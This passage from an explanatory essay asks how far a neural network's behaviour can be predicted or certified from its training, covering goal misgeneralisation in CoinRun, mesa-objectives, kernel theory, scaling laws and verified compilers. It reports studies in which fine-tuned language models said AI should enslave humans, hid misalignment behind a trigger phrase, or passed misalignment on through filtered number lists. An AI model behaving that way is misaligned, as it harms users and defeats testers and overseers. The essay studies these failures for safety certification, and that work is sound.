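McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm. They compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of candidate answers that are close together on one circle, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues report this pattern in networks of several depths and architectures, and prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which was 59 in the earlier experiments.

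Both descriptions can be accurate, and which one to use depends on the claim someone wants to certify. The shared plan may be enough to explain why the networks add correctly, but it doesn't predict how removing some of a network's circles will change its accuracy, since Clock and Pizza respond differently.

### A goal that fits the training levels

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and training adjusts it to collect more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers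 then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, just as (0.5, 0.5) and (1.2, −0.2) had the same loss. The researchers then made the end wall permeable to find out more exactly what the agent had learned. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which counts against the idea that it was aiming for the wall. The coin still had a little influence, since the agent picked it up slightly more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident.

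Unlike the differences between BERT models, this result was consistent across seeds. The training data allowed several goals, and the algorithm learned the same one each time. Langosco and colleagues think "go right" was easier to learn, though researchers dispute how far a general preference for simplicity explains what networks learn. A certifier who trained ten agents and saw them all behave alike could not have told from that whether they were pursuing the coin.

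The failure became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make agents go to the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different training method, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels but received no reward there. These remedies depend on someone having noticed the ambiguity. In the game CoinRun it is obvious once pointed out, but the developer of a general-purpose system would have to identify the relevant ambiguities among a vast number of possible ones.

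### The outer objective and a learned objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out what would make it literally true to say that a model "wants" something, as in "the CoinRun agent wants to go right". It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the search that led to its shape.

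A trained network usually doesn't run a search of its own, but in principle it could. There would then be two optimisers with two objectives. Programmers write down the outer objective, which is the loss or reward that the training algorithm uses to select weights. The learned objective is whatever the model's own search optimises for, and nobody specifies it directly. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective and the mesa-objective. They also define a behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap, which runs no search, trivially has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

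The outer objective can influence the learned one only indirectly, because training scores the model's behavior and not its goal. In one example, a button switches on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent is rewarded for light. An agent that seeks light and an agent that seeks button presses will both press the button as often as they can. They get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. They will behave differently if a later environment contains a button that isn't connected to a lamp.

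Hubinger and colleagues argue that when the training environment doesn't distinguish between many objectives, most models with a learned objective will have the wrong one, because only one of the candidates is intended. Like Flint's counting argument about tangled programs, this argument is weakened by the fact that training does not choose among the candidates at random. It does establish that a good training score isn't enough evidence that a model has the right objective.

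Most of the experiments above don't bear directly on learned objectives. The two-input model contains no search, and the studies of image classifiers and language models compare outputs without looking for a search. These experiments show only that models with the same loss can behave differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms in the modular addition networks aren't searches either, but they confirm that networks with the same answers can have different internal workings. This is why Hubinger and colleagues say that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser.

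CoinRun comes closest, but it is easy to overstate. It shows that the agent's behavioural objective differed from the outer objective. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". An agent with a fixed habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same results without representing any goal. They also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training. It gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. That looks more like a stored objective, but the agent ran straight past those positions when the wall was permeable, so the part that chooses its actions was not searching for the positions the critic rated highest.

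To show that the agent has a learned objective, someone would have to find in the finished network both a representation of the goal and a procedure that searches for ways to reach it. Zhong and colleagues succeeded at a comparable analysis, but their network's only task was to add two numbers below 59.

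## How far can a model's behaviour be predicted from its training?

For the model with two inputs, a short formula gave the trained model's output on any input once the starting weights were known. Researchers have an equally explicit formula for one kind of neural network, but it is exact only for networks of infinite width. For networks used in practice, researchers can forecast the average loss quite well before training starts, but they are much worse at forecasting particular behaviours.

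### Very wide networks

The width of a network is the number of neurons (its basic computing units) in each layer. To see why great width helps, suppose that training corrects a model's output on one example, x′. How much does its output on another input, x, change as a result? For a small step, the change is proportional to a quantity called the kernel:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope at x) × (slope at x′)

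The slope is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. In the two-input model the slopes are the inputs, so the kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. For a training example (t, t) and the new input (1, −1), the kernel is t − t = 0, so training never changed the output for that input.

In most models the kernel changes during training. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, its kernel for inputs x and x′ is (u² + v²) × x × x′. Every training step changes u and v, and so changes how much the next correction on one input will affect the output for another. This makes it very hard to solve the whole course of training on paper.

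Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this difficulty disappears as the width goes to infinity. Random differences between neurons average out, so the kernel at the start no longer depends on the seed. It depends only on the network's depth, the function each neuron applies and the spread of the starting weights. It also stays constant during training, because each weight barely moves. With squared error, the result of training then has an explicit formula. For a single training example x₁ with correct output y₁, it is

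final output at x = starting output at x + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] × (y₁ − starting output at x₁)

If training has to raise the output on the example by 4 and the ratio of the kernels is one half, the output at x rises by 2. With many examples, a matrix calculation called kernel regression replaces the ratio. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide finite network gives the same answer as kernel regression on any given input.

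So a certifier could work out what these networks will do without running the training. The model still wouldn't be fully legible, because the formula needs a kernel value for every pair of training examples, which is a trillion values for a million examples. Someone could calculate any single output from those values and still have no short account of what the model does.

Practical networks also differ from the limit in how their inner neurons change. When each weight barely moves, the inner neurons respond to data much as they did before training, and only the sum of many tiny changes affects the output. In most successful networks, the inner neurons come to respond to useful patterns, which researchers call feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which feature learning depends on the scale of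 the network's output. A network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With its output scaled by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the directions that the three neurons use. With the output scaled by 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls.

Some researchers think the contrast is overstated. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) narrows the claim that the kernel limit learns no features, noting that one well-known comparison covers only a special kind of network with a single hidden layer. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists representation learning, transfer between tasks and robustness among the things that kernel theory does not fully explain in practical networks, and a safety certifier would care about all three.

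*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested how wide a network has to be before the theory applies. One test measured how much the slopes change when the weights move a certain distance from their starting values. A theorem about fast training requires this measure to be at most 1/2. For a shallow network with only 16 training examples, it was still above 1/2 at a width of ten million. For an image classifier of a common design, it was many orders of magnitude too high, and adding data made it worse. This condition is sufficient, so a network that fails it might still behave roughly as the kernel predicts. But in a direct comparison, the predictions of a small network of ordinary width differed greatly from those of the infinite network.

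The kernel may be a better guide to fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning. If so, the theory could help predict how a small amount of extra training will change a model, even though it can't predict the starting model.

### Forecasting the loss

Where nobody can solve training exactly, researchers look for regularities in averages. The best known are scaling laws. Within one family of networks, the final loss on test data falls as a power of the computing used, the amount of data or the number of weights. For computing, C, the simplest form is

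loss = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found a value of b of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times as much lowers it by about 21 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing.

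This forecast was made before the model existed, but it came from measuring smaller models, not from reading the training code. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture.

Another regularity concerns how steeply the loss surface curves. In the one-weight example, the curvature is 8 everywhere, and gradient descent fails to settle if the learning rate is above 2/8, or 0.25. In a large network the curvature varies from place to place. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which it typically rises during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, and then hovers there. These experiments computed each step from all the training data at once, which is rare in practice. Later work modelled the whole path of the weights as a smoother path with a penalty on curvature, and the predictions closely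 matched experiments. Researchers can therefore predict quite a lot about the course of training, but they can't tell from the curvature what the model will do when somebody asks it for medical advice.

Predicting a model's average loss is not enough to predict which abilities it will have. Suppose an ability affects only one token in 10,000. If the model's loss on those tokens falls by 2, which is a large improvement, the average falls by only 0.0002. The ability could therefore appear without a noticeable change in the loss curve. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, says that forecasting a particular capability or benchmark from scale is much harder and noisier than forecasting overall performance.

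In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. The GPT-4 report describes a trend that reversed. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

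### Is training too complex to predict?

Stein and Raidl argue that a model's behaviour is hard to predict because of the dynamics of training. They say training shares three properties with complex natural systems such as weather and animal populations: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context, which for a network means its training data.

They illustrate the first with the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

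x(next) = r × x × (1 − x)

The logistic map repeatedly replaces x with rx(1 − x). This rule is much shorter than any training program, yet a small change at the start makes a large difference at the end. With r = 4, a start of 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten steps, while a start of 0.52 gives 0.996. These figures exaggerate the effect a little, because after two steps the second sequence is almost exactly one step ahead of the first, and much of the gap at step ten comes from that offset. But the remaining differences also grow.

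Anyone who knows the starting value exactly can still find the tenth value by doing the ten steps. Machine-learning researchers can do the same for a training run because they have every starting weight, unlike weather forecasters, who never have exact measurements. But the researchers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of a result without the exact calculation.

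Stein and Raidl's evidence on initial conditions is weaker than the logistic map suggests. It comes mainly from two studies, by Glorot and Bengio in 2010 and by He and colleagues in 2015. Both compared initialisation strategies, meaning the distributions from which a program draws the starting weights. In the earlier study, changing the strategy changed the test error by up to 12 per cent for one type of neuron. In the later one, it determined whether a network converged at all. Stein and Raidl themselves say that the strategy matters more than the precise values of the weights, whereas in a chaotic system the precise values would matter.

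A certifier can read the strategy in the training code, whereas a tiny difference in one weight would be easy to miss. Both studies also proposed better strategies, derived by calculating how the size of a signal changes from layer to layer. The problem therefore looks more like a design fault that theory helped to fix than a source of opacity that can't be removed. The comparisons between seeds in the previous section are better evidence on sensitivity to precise weight values. Average accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but answers to individual questions often did.

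Feedback arises because each weight's update changes the gradient for the others. Stein and Raidl think this may be why nobody has a usable formula for the weights of a realistic network during training. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of biased tests and vague concepts. A simpler, higher-level description may still be possible. As Stein and Raidl note, ecologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without following individual animals. Scaling laws similarly describe networks without following individual weights.

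Koh and Liang (2017) tested a model's sensitivity to its data by changing one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. After retraining, the model's predictions flipped on 16 of 30 test images. Someone inspecting the training images would have had no warning of this. But Koh and Liang found the change by using a mathematical estimate of how each training image influences the model's predictions, so the effect was at least partly predictable by calculation.

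Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", since removing these three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They are right to hedge. Their argument makes it doubtful that anyone will predict individual weights without running the training, and even optimists such as Simon and colleagues agree. They call a detailed theory of individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless", but they expect a successful theory of averages, like the one physicists have for gases. They also point out that few fast-moving sciences have such good access to what they study.

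So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A certifier needs to know whether the property in the specification is the kind of average that such a theory could predict. The theory could probably predict the error rate on ordinary inputs, but probably not whether a model will ever help someone break into a bank.

### Two surprises from readable data

Two 2025 experiments on fine-tuning language models show that training data may have effects that nobody would expect from reading it.

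In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

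In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Because the security-class dataset contained the same flawed code as the original, a scan of the code alone could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

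Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

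*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), offers an explanation. The team found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to character types, including a "toxic persona" whose activity predicted whether a model would give misaligned answers. On this account, the model had already learned to represent such a character in pretraining, and training on the insecure code made that representation more active. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. The explanation fits the controls, since writing flawed code for a class doesn't suggest a malicious character. But the researchers reached it by examining trained models after the unexpected misalignment had been discovered.

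In the other, stranger experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to keep only numbers in a fixed format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls about 12 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60 per cent. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

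The same method also transferred misalignment from one model to another. The researchers took numbers generated by a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls. The effect generally disappeared when the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them had different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden meaning that any model could learn.

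The linear approximation from the theory of wide networks helps to explain this. Call the model that produces the data the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. Suppose both start from the same weights, and somebody then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, let g be the list of slopes of the output. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by g · d, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A gradient step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of

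(g · d) × g

This step's component along d is proportional to (g · d)², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, can't move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. If the student starts from different weights, d is no longer the difference between the two models and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step, but it doesn't fully cover their main experiments, which used many steps and filtered text. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) trace much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

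Both surprises now have partial explanations, and subliminal learning follows from a fairly simple theorem. A certifier who knew the theorem would at least ask which model had produced the training data and whether it shared a base with the model being trained, which inspecting the data for objectionable content would not have revealed.

### Does a bias towards simplicity narrow the outcomes?

Models fine-tuned to follow instructions mostly do so even on requests that were not in the training data. Developers could not rely on this if training picked at random among all the models that fit the data. Optimists explain it by a bias in training towards simple functions, which greatly narrows the range of likely results.

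There is good evidence for some bias of this kind. Networks with the nonlinear parts removed learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. They also describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of different models tend to become more alike as the models improve, although recent work found that this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

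These findings further weaken the counting arguments of Flint and of Hubinger and colleagues, but they don't show that the simple model is the one the developers wanted. In CoinRun, the agents trained from every seed learned "go right", which was probably the simpler goal.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to make the worry precise. This theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrives. The learner gives most probability to the region of weights with the lowest value of

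n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures complexity. Hoogland explains λ through the volume of weights that do almost as well as the best in the region. If the loss is allowed to be worse by a small amount ε, that volume grows in proportion to ε^λ. In the one-weight example, the weights with a loss below ε fill an interval of length √ε, so λ is 1/2. Lower values mean that more settings of the weights are nearly as good, and this is the sense in which the solution is simple.

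Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, unintended one, but its λ is 50 higher. The learner favours the unintended solution as long as 0.01 × n is less than 50 × log n. With the natural logarithm, and ignoring smaller terms in the formula, this holds up to about 54,500 examples, after which the learner favours the intended solution. A developer could therefore write data for which the intended behaviour is uniquely best and still get a different behaviour, because there was too little data to outweigh the difference in complexity.

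Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent differs from this idealised learner, but they cite one experiment in which small transformers behaved similarly. The transformers first approached a simpler solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. Whether a preference for simplicity helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the simpler solution is the one that generalises.

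In emergent misalignment, a bias towards simple solutions may produce behaviour that developers don't want. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field while behaving normally elsewhere, but they had to add a penalty to training to get this result. The broadly misaligned solution was more efficient and more stable, though a person might have expected the narrow change to be simpler. Without a way to calculate what is simple for a particular network, it is easier to use simplicity to explain a result afterwards than to predict it.

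Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to make such calculations possible. They argue that patterns in the data shape structures inside the model, and that these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. They propose to give the study of these structures a firmer mathematical basis and to work out which patterns developers should put into the data to produce a given structure. Reinforcement learning makes both tasks harder, because the model's actions affect the data it learns from. The researchers concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

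Hoogland compares the situation to the early history of steam power. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. A proper theory of heat came decades later. He takes this as a reason to work on theory now, and he is probably right, since engineers were building ever more powerful engines. But the committee's remedies did not depend on that theory, and an inspector could check each of them on a finished boiler.

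### Studying a model through its development

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, thinks that people who study language models focus too much on the finished model. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compares interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to biology, where an organism's structure makes sense only in light of its evolution.

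Saphra's best example concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, the network's performance improved, although someone who examined only the finished network would naturally conclude that it needs them. Saphra suggests that such neurons may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training. Switching one off in the finished network doesn't show whether it is vestigial, because other parts may have come to interact with it, and the damage may not reflect what the neuron does.

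The timing of changes can also provide evidence that a structure is responsible for an ability, since the two should appear at about the same time. Saphra describes a language model that became much better at some difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed. She also treats variation between seeds as a tool. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only in their seeds, a real connection between them is much more likely than if a researcher has seen them together in one model.

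This work could improve predictions. A developer who knew that a certain structure usually comes before a dangerous ability could check for that structure during training and stop the run if it appeared. But Saphra warns that small events early in training can set a model back in ways it never recovers from, while other events that look important turn out not to matter. A pattern from past runs may therefore not hold in the next one, and someone would still have to check whether the finished model had the ability.

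Few outsiders can do such research on the largest models. Saphra says that companies rarely release checkpoints, even when they allow some access to a model's internals, and that researchers hardly ever see more than one training run of a large model. With a single run, they can still follow the order in which structures and abilities appear, but they can't compare seeds to find out which structures and abilities occur together.

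## What does a proof about the training procedure guarantee about the model?

Nobody can yet predict most particular behaviours from training, but a certifier might still hope to prove something about the training algorithm that holds for every model it produces. This works for compilers, which translate the source code that programmers write into machine code that processors run and hardly anyone reads. Computer scientists have proved a realistic compiler correct, and the proof covers every program it translates.

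### Three ways to trust a compiler

Engineers who write critical software sometimes prove that their source code behaves correctly. A compiler bug can make those proofs worthless, because the processor runs the machine code, not the source. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes work on CompCert, a compiler that translates a large part of C for a processor popular in avionics.

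Before proving anything, Leroy had to decide what a compiler must preserve. He takes a program's behaviour to be its trace of inputs and outputs. He considers it too strict to require exactly the same behaviours from source code and machine code, because the C language leaves the order of some calculations open and the compiler has to pick one. A good compiler also deletes a division whose result the program never uses, even if that division could have crashed it. Leroy therefore requires only that if the source program S doesn't go wrong, the compiled program C doesn't go wrong either and does only what S could have done. The formulas below write this relation as S ≈ C.

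He also considers a weaker requirement, in which the compiler only has to preserve whether the program meets its specification:

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiler has changed what the program does but has met the weaker requirement.

One way to get assurance is to verify the compiler itself. A verified compiler comes with a formal proof that, for every S and C,

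Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

The definition also allows the compiler to report an error instead of returning code. Leroy points out that a compiler that reports an error for every program would satisfy the definition but be useless. He relies on ordinary testing to show that a compiler succeeds on the programs people care about.

Engineers can instead leave the compiler unproved and examine each thing it produces. They write a validator, a program that compares S with C and returns true or false, and prove that, for every S and C,

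Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ S ≈ C

A verified validator never accepts bad code, but it will sometimes reject good code because no program can decide in every case whether S ≈ C.

A certifying compiler returns a proof along with the code:

CComp(S) = OK(C, π)

Here π is a proof that the code C meets a specification, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The recipient runs a small proof-checker on π and doesn't have to trust the compiler or the sender. When the property is simple enough, the proof can be just a set of annotations, as in the checks on Java programs.

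Leroy then shows that an unverified compiler with a verified validator is as good as a verified compiler. He builds a new compiler, Comp′, out of the two:

1. Run Comp on S. If it reports an error, report an error.
2. If it returns C, run Validate(S, C).
3. If the answer is true, return C. Otherwise report an error.

The proof that Comp′ is a verified compiler takes one line. Comp′ returns C only if Validate(S, C) is true, and in that case S ≈ C. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about Comp, which could be full of bugs or produce code at random. Leroy recommends this method where the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains that CompCert uses direct proofs for most stages of the translation and verified validators for a few optimisations.

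A proof about the procedure can also serve as a certificate for a single product. In theory, a developer with a verified compiler could attach the compiler's general proof to each compiled program. Leroy notes that this certificate would be huge, because it would cover every program the compiler could translate.

### Training has no source program

In machine learning, the counterpart of Comp is a training algorithm that takes data D and a seed s and returns a model M. A counterpart for S is harder to find. The relation S ≈ C compares two programs, each of which does something definite on every input, but training examples specify the right output only for the inputs they contain. The models in the two-input example all fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on (1, −1). The data has no meaning at that input, so it makes no sense to ask which model preserved it. The loss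 is a program, but it can't fill the role of S either, because it scores answers instead of producing them.

The weaker requirement, applied to training, would be that a model meets the specification whenever its training data does. This requirement also fails, as two experiments show. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, training on harmless-looking lists of numbers made a model misaligned. The CoinRun agents were supposed to fetch a coin, and the coin was in the right place in every training level, but the trained agents still did not meet that specification.

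Without a source program to copy, somebody has to write the specification separately and prove something of this form for every D, s and M:

Train(D, s) = OK(M) ⟹ M ⊨ Spec

"For every D" is a heavy demand. Gradient descent will usually learn a forbidden behaviour if the data demonstrates it often enough, so no ordinary training algorithm could meet this condition for an interesting specification. An algorithm that can refuse to return a model could, and Leroy's construction shows how to make one. Suppose somebody has a verified checker, a program that examines a finished model and for which

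Check(M) = true ⟹ M ⊨ Spec

Train′ is the procedure that trains a model, runs the checker on it, and returns the model only if it passes. Train′ is a verified training algorithm by the same one-line argument.

The construction applies to training as well as to compilers because it does not depend on how the compiler works. For the same reason, the guarantee comes entirely from the checker, not from training. A certifier who has the checker could apply it to a model from any source.

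Writing the checker for a trained model is much harder than writing a validator for a compiler. Leroy's validator can compare the source program S with the compiled code C piece by piece, and the compiler can help by recording which parts correspond. Training leaves no such correspondence between the specification and the weights, so the checker has to work from the finished model alone, as researchers do when they verify particular networks.

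Compilers also have an advantage over training because proofs about their individual stages can be combined. CompCert translates in 14 stages, and Leroy can prove each one separately because two stages that each preserve meaning also preserve it when run in sequence. Training also runs in stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, but an assurance about the model after one stage may not hold after the next, as Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

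Some researchers do build a refusal into training, but they use a statistical test where Leroy uses a proof. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models that learn from people's judgements of their answers. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of its data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound that the candidate's true level of unsafe behaviour is very unlikely to exceed. It returns the model if this bound is within the permitted limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. An earlier paper in this line, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), acknowledges that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies its guarantee, just as the compiler that always fails does. It suggests that when the algorithm finds no solution, users can go back to the system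 that already makes the decisions, if there is one.

Retraining after a failed check weakens the guarantee from a statistical test, but not the guarantee from a proof. A verified checker never accepts a model that violates the specification, so developers can retrain and recheck as often as they like. If a statistical test passes an unsafe model 5 per cent of the time, and a developer submits 20 unsafe candidates in turn, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Developers routinely adjust the settings and retrain after a failure, so a certificate based on a statistical test should record how many candidates failed before one passed.

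*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these algorithms can certify the solution they return, but can't regulate a model that somebody else has already trained.

### A correct proof about gradients

Proofs about training code exist. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, set out to eliminate programming errors from a training system. Such errors are hard to find because bad training has many other possible causes, including noisy data and a poor choice of architecture. They mention a fault in Theano, a training library then almost ten years old, that made the loss on one model diverge partway through training. Theano's developers agreed only after various experiments that the cause was probably a programming error, and they hadn't found the error when the paper appeared.

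The method uses a proof assistant called Lean, in which a person can write a program, state a theorem about it and construct a proof that a computer checks. A small example in the paper concerns the function log(1 + eˣ). A programmer needs its slope and writes

1/(1 + eˣ)

When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean works out the true slope and reduces the theorem to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

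This is false in general, so the proof can't be completed, and the right-hand side shows what the program should have been. A quick test might have missed the mistake, because both sides equal one half at x = 0.

Selsam and colleagues used this method to build a training system called Certigrad. It handles models that make random choices as they run, so the gradient it calculates varies from one run to the next. The main theorem establishes that these gradients are unbiased:

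average of the calculated gradients = gradient of the average loss

The theorem covers every model that can be built from the system's components and meets certain conditions, for example that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. Attempting the proof exposed two errors in the faster version of the code and some conditions missing from the theorem. The researchers then trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, a standard training library, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer.

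The proof assumes exact real numbers, but Certigrad runs on rounded ones, which Selsam and colleagues admit "technically invalidates the specification". It also uses an outside library for its matrix arithmetic, which they did not verify. They consider rounding errors well understood and say that others could verify these parts too.

Even if somebody did, the theorem would establish very little about the finished model. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss. In the one-weight example, every gradient is exactly right even when the learning rate is too high for the weight to settle. When training does reach a low loss, the theorem doesn't determine which of the possible models results. All three models in the two-input example came from correct gradients. The theorem also holds whatever the loss function is, so it would apply equally to a developer who was deliberately training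 a model to write insecure code.

Certigrad does what its designers wanted. If a model trained with it behaves badly, developers can largely rule out a wrong gradient and look at the data, the loss and the settings. Mathematical results about training, such as the theorem on very wide networks, also assume that the code computes the gradient correctly, and a proof like this supports that assumption. A proof about the procedure can be enough for a few properties because they belong to the procedure. One is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result.

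### What TorchLean adds

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Certigrad left open. The model that developers verify may differ slightly from the one they run, because they usually train a network in one system, export it to another format and give the exported copy to a verification tool. Each conversion can alter the network. If the exported copy treats the edges of an image differently, for example, its certificate is valid for that copy but not for the network the developers meant to verify.

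TorchLean, which also runs inside Lean, represents a network as a single graph of basic operations and uses that graph to train the network, run it and prove things about it. George and colleagues prove that if the derivative of each operation is correct, the system calculates the correct derivative of the whole graph. Certigrad has a similar result, but TorchLean's is about the same graph as any later proof about the trained model.

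TorchLean also models rounded arithmetic exactly, down to the individual bits of a 32-bit number, but this makes computation much slower. In one experiment, refining a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of rounding.

The part that bears most directly on the finished model is a checker. An outside program, which nobody has to trust, analyses a trained network G and produces a certificate C for some property Φ. Lean then checks the certificate, and the intended theorem has the form

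checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ G has property Φ

This combines two of Leroy's options. The outside program supplies evidence with its answer, as a certifying compiler does, and only the checker has to be proved correct. In one demonstration, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 349 of 360 test images right, and the checker confirmed for 318 of them that changing each pixel value by up to 0.02 would not alter the answer. That guarantee came from examining the trained classifier, not from the theorem about gradients, which would hold even if the classifier got every image wrong.

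George and colleagues do not verify the code for graphics processors, which performs nearly all the computation in large-scale training. They treat its agreement with the verified definitions as an assumption that developers should state and test. CompCert had similar gaps, since its parser, assembler and linker were unverified when Leroy described it, but those gaps lay at the two ends of a proof that otherwise ran from source code to machine code. TorchLean has no proof connecting the training data to the model's behavior, and verifying more of the graphics-processor code would not provide one.

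### Guarantees with a percentage attached

Learning theory offers weaker guarantees that hold with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Two guarantees with the same percentage can mean different things, because the probability may come from random test inputs, random training data or something else.

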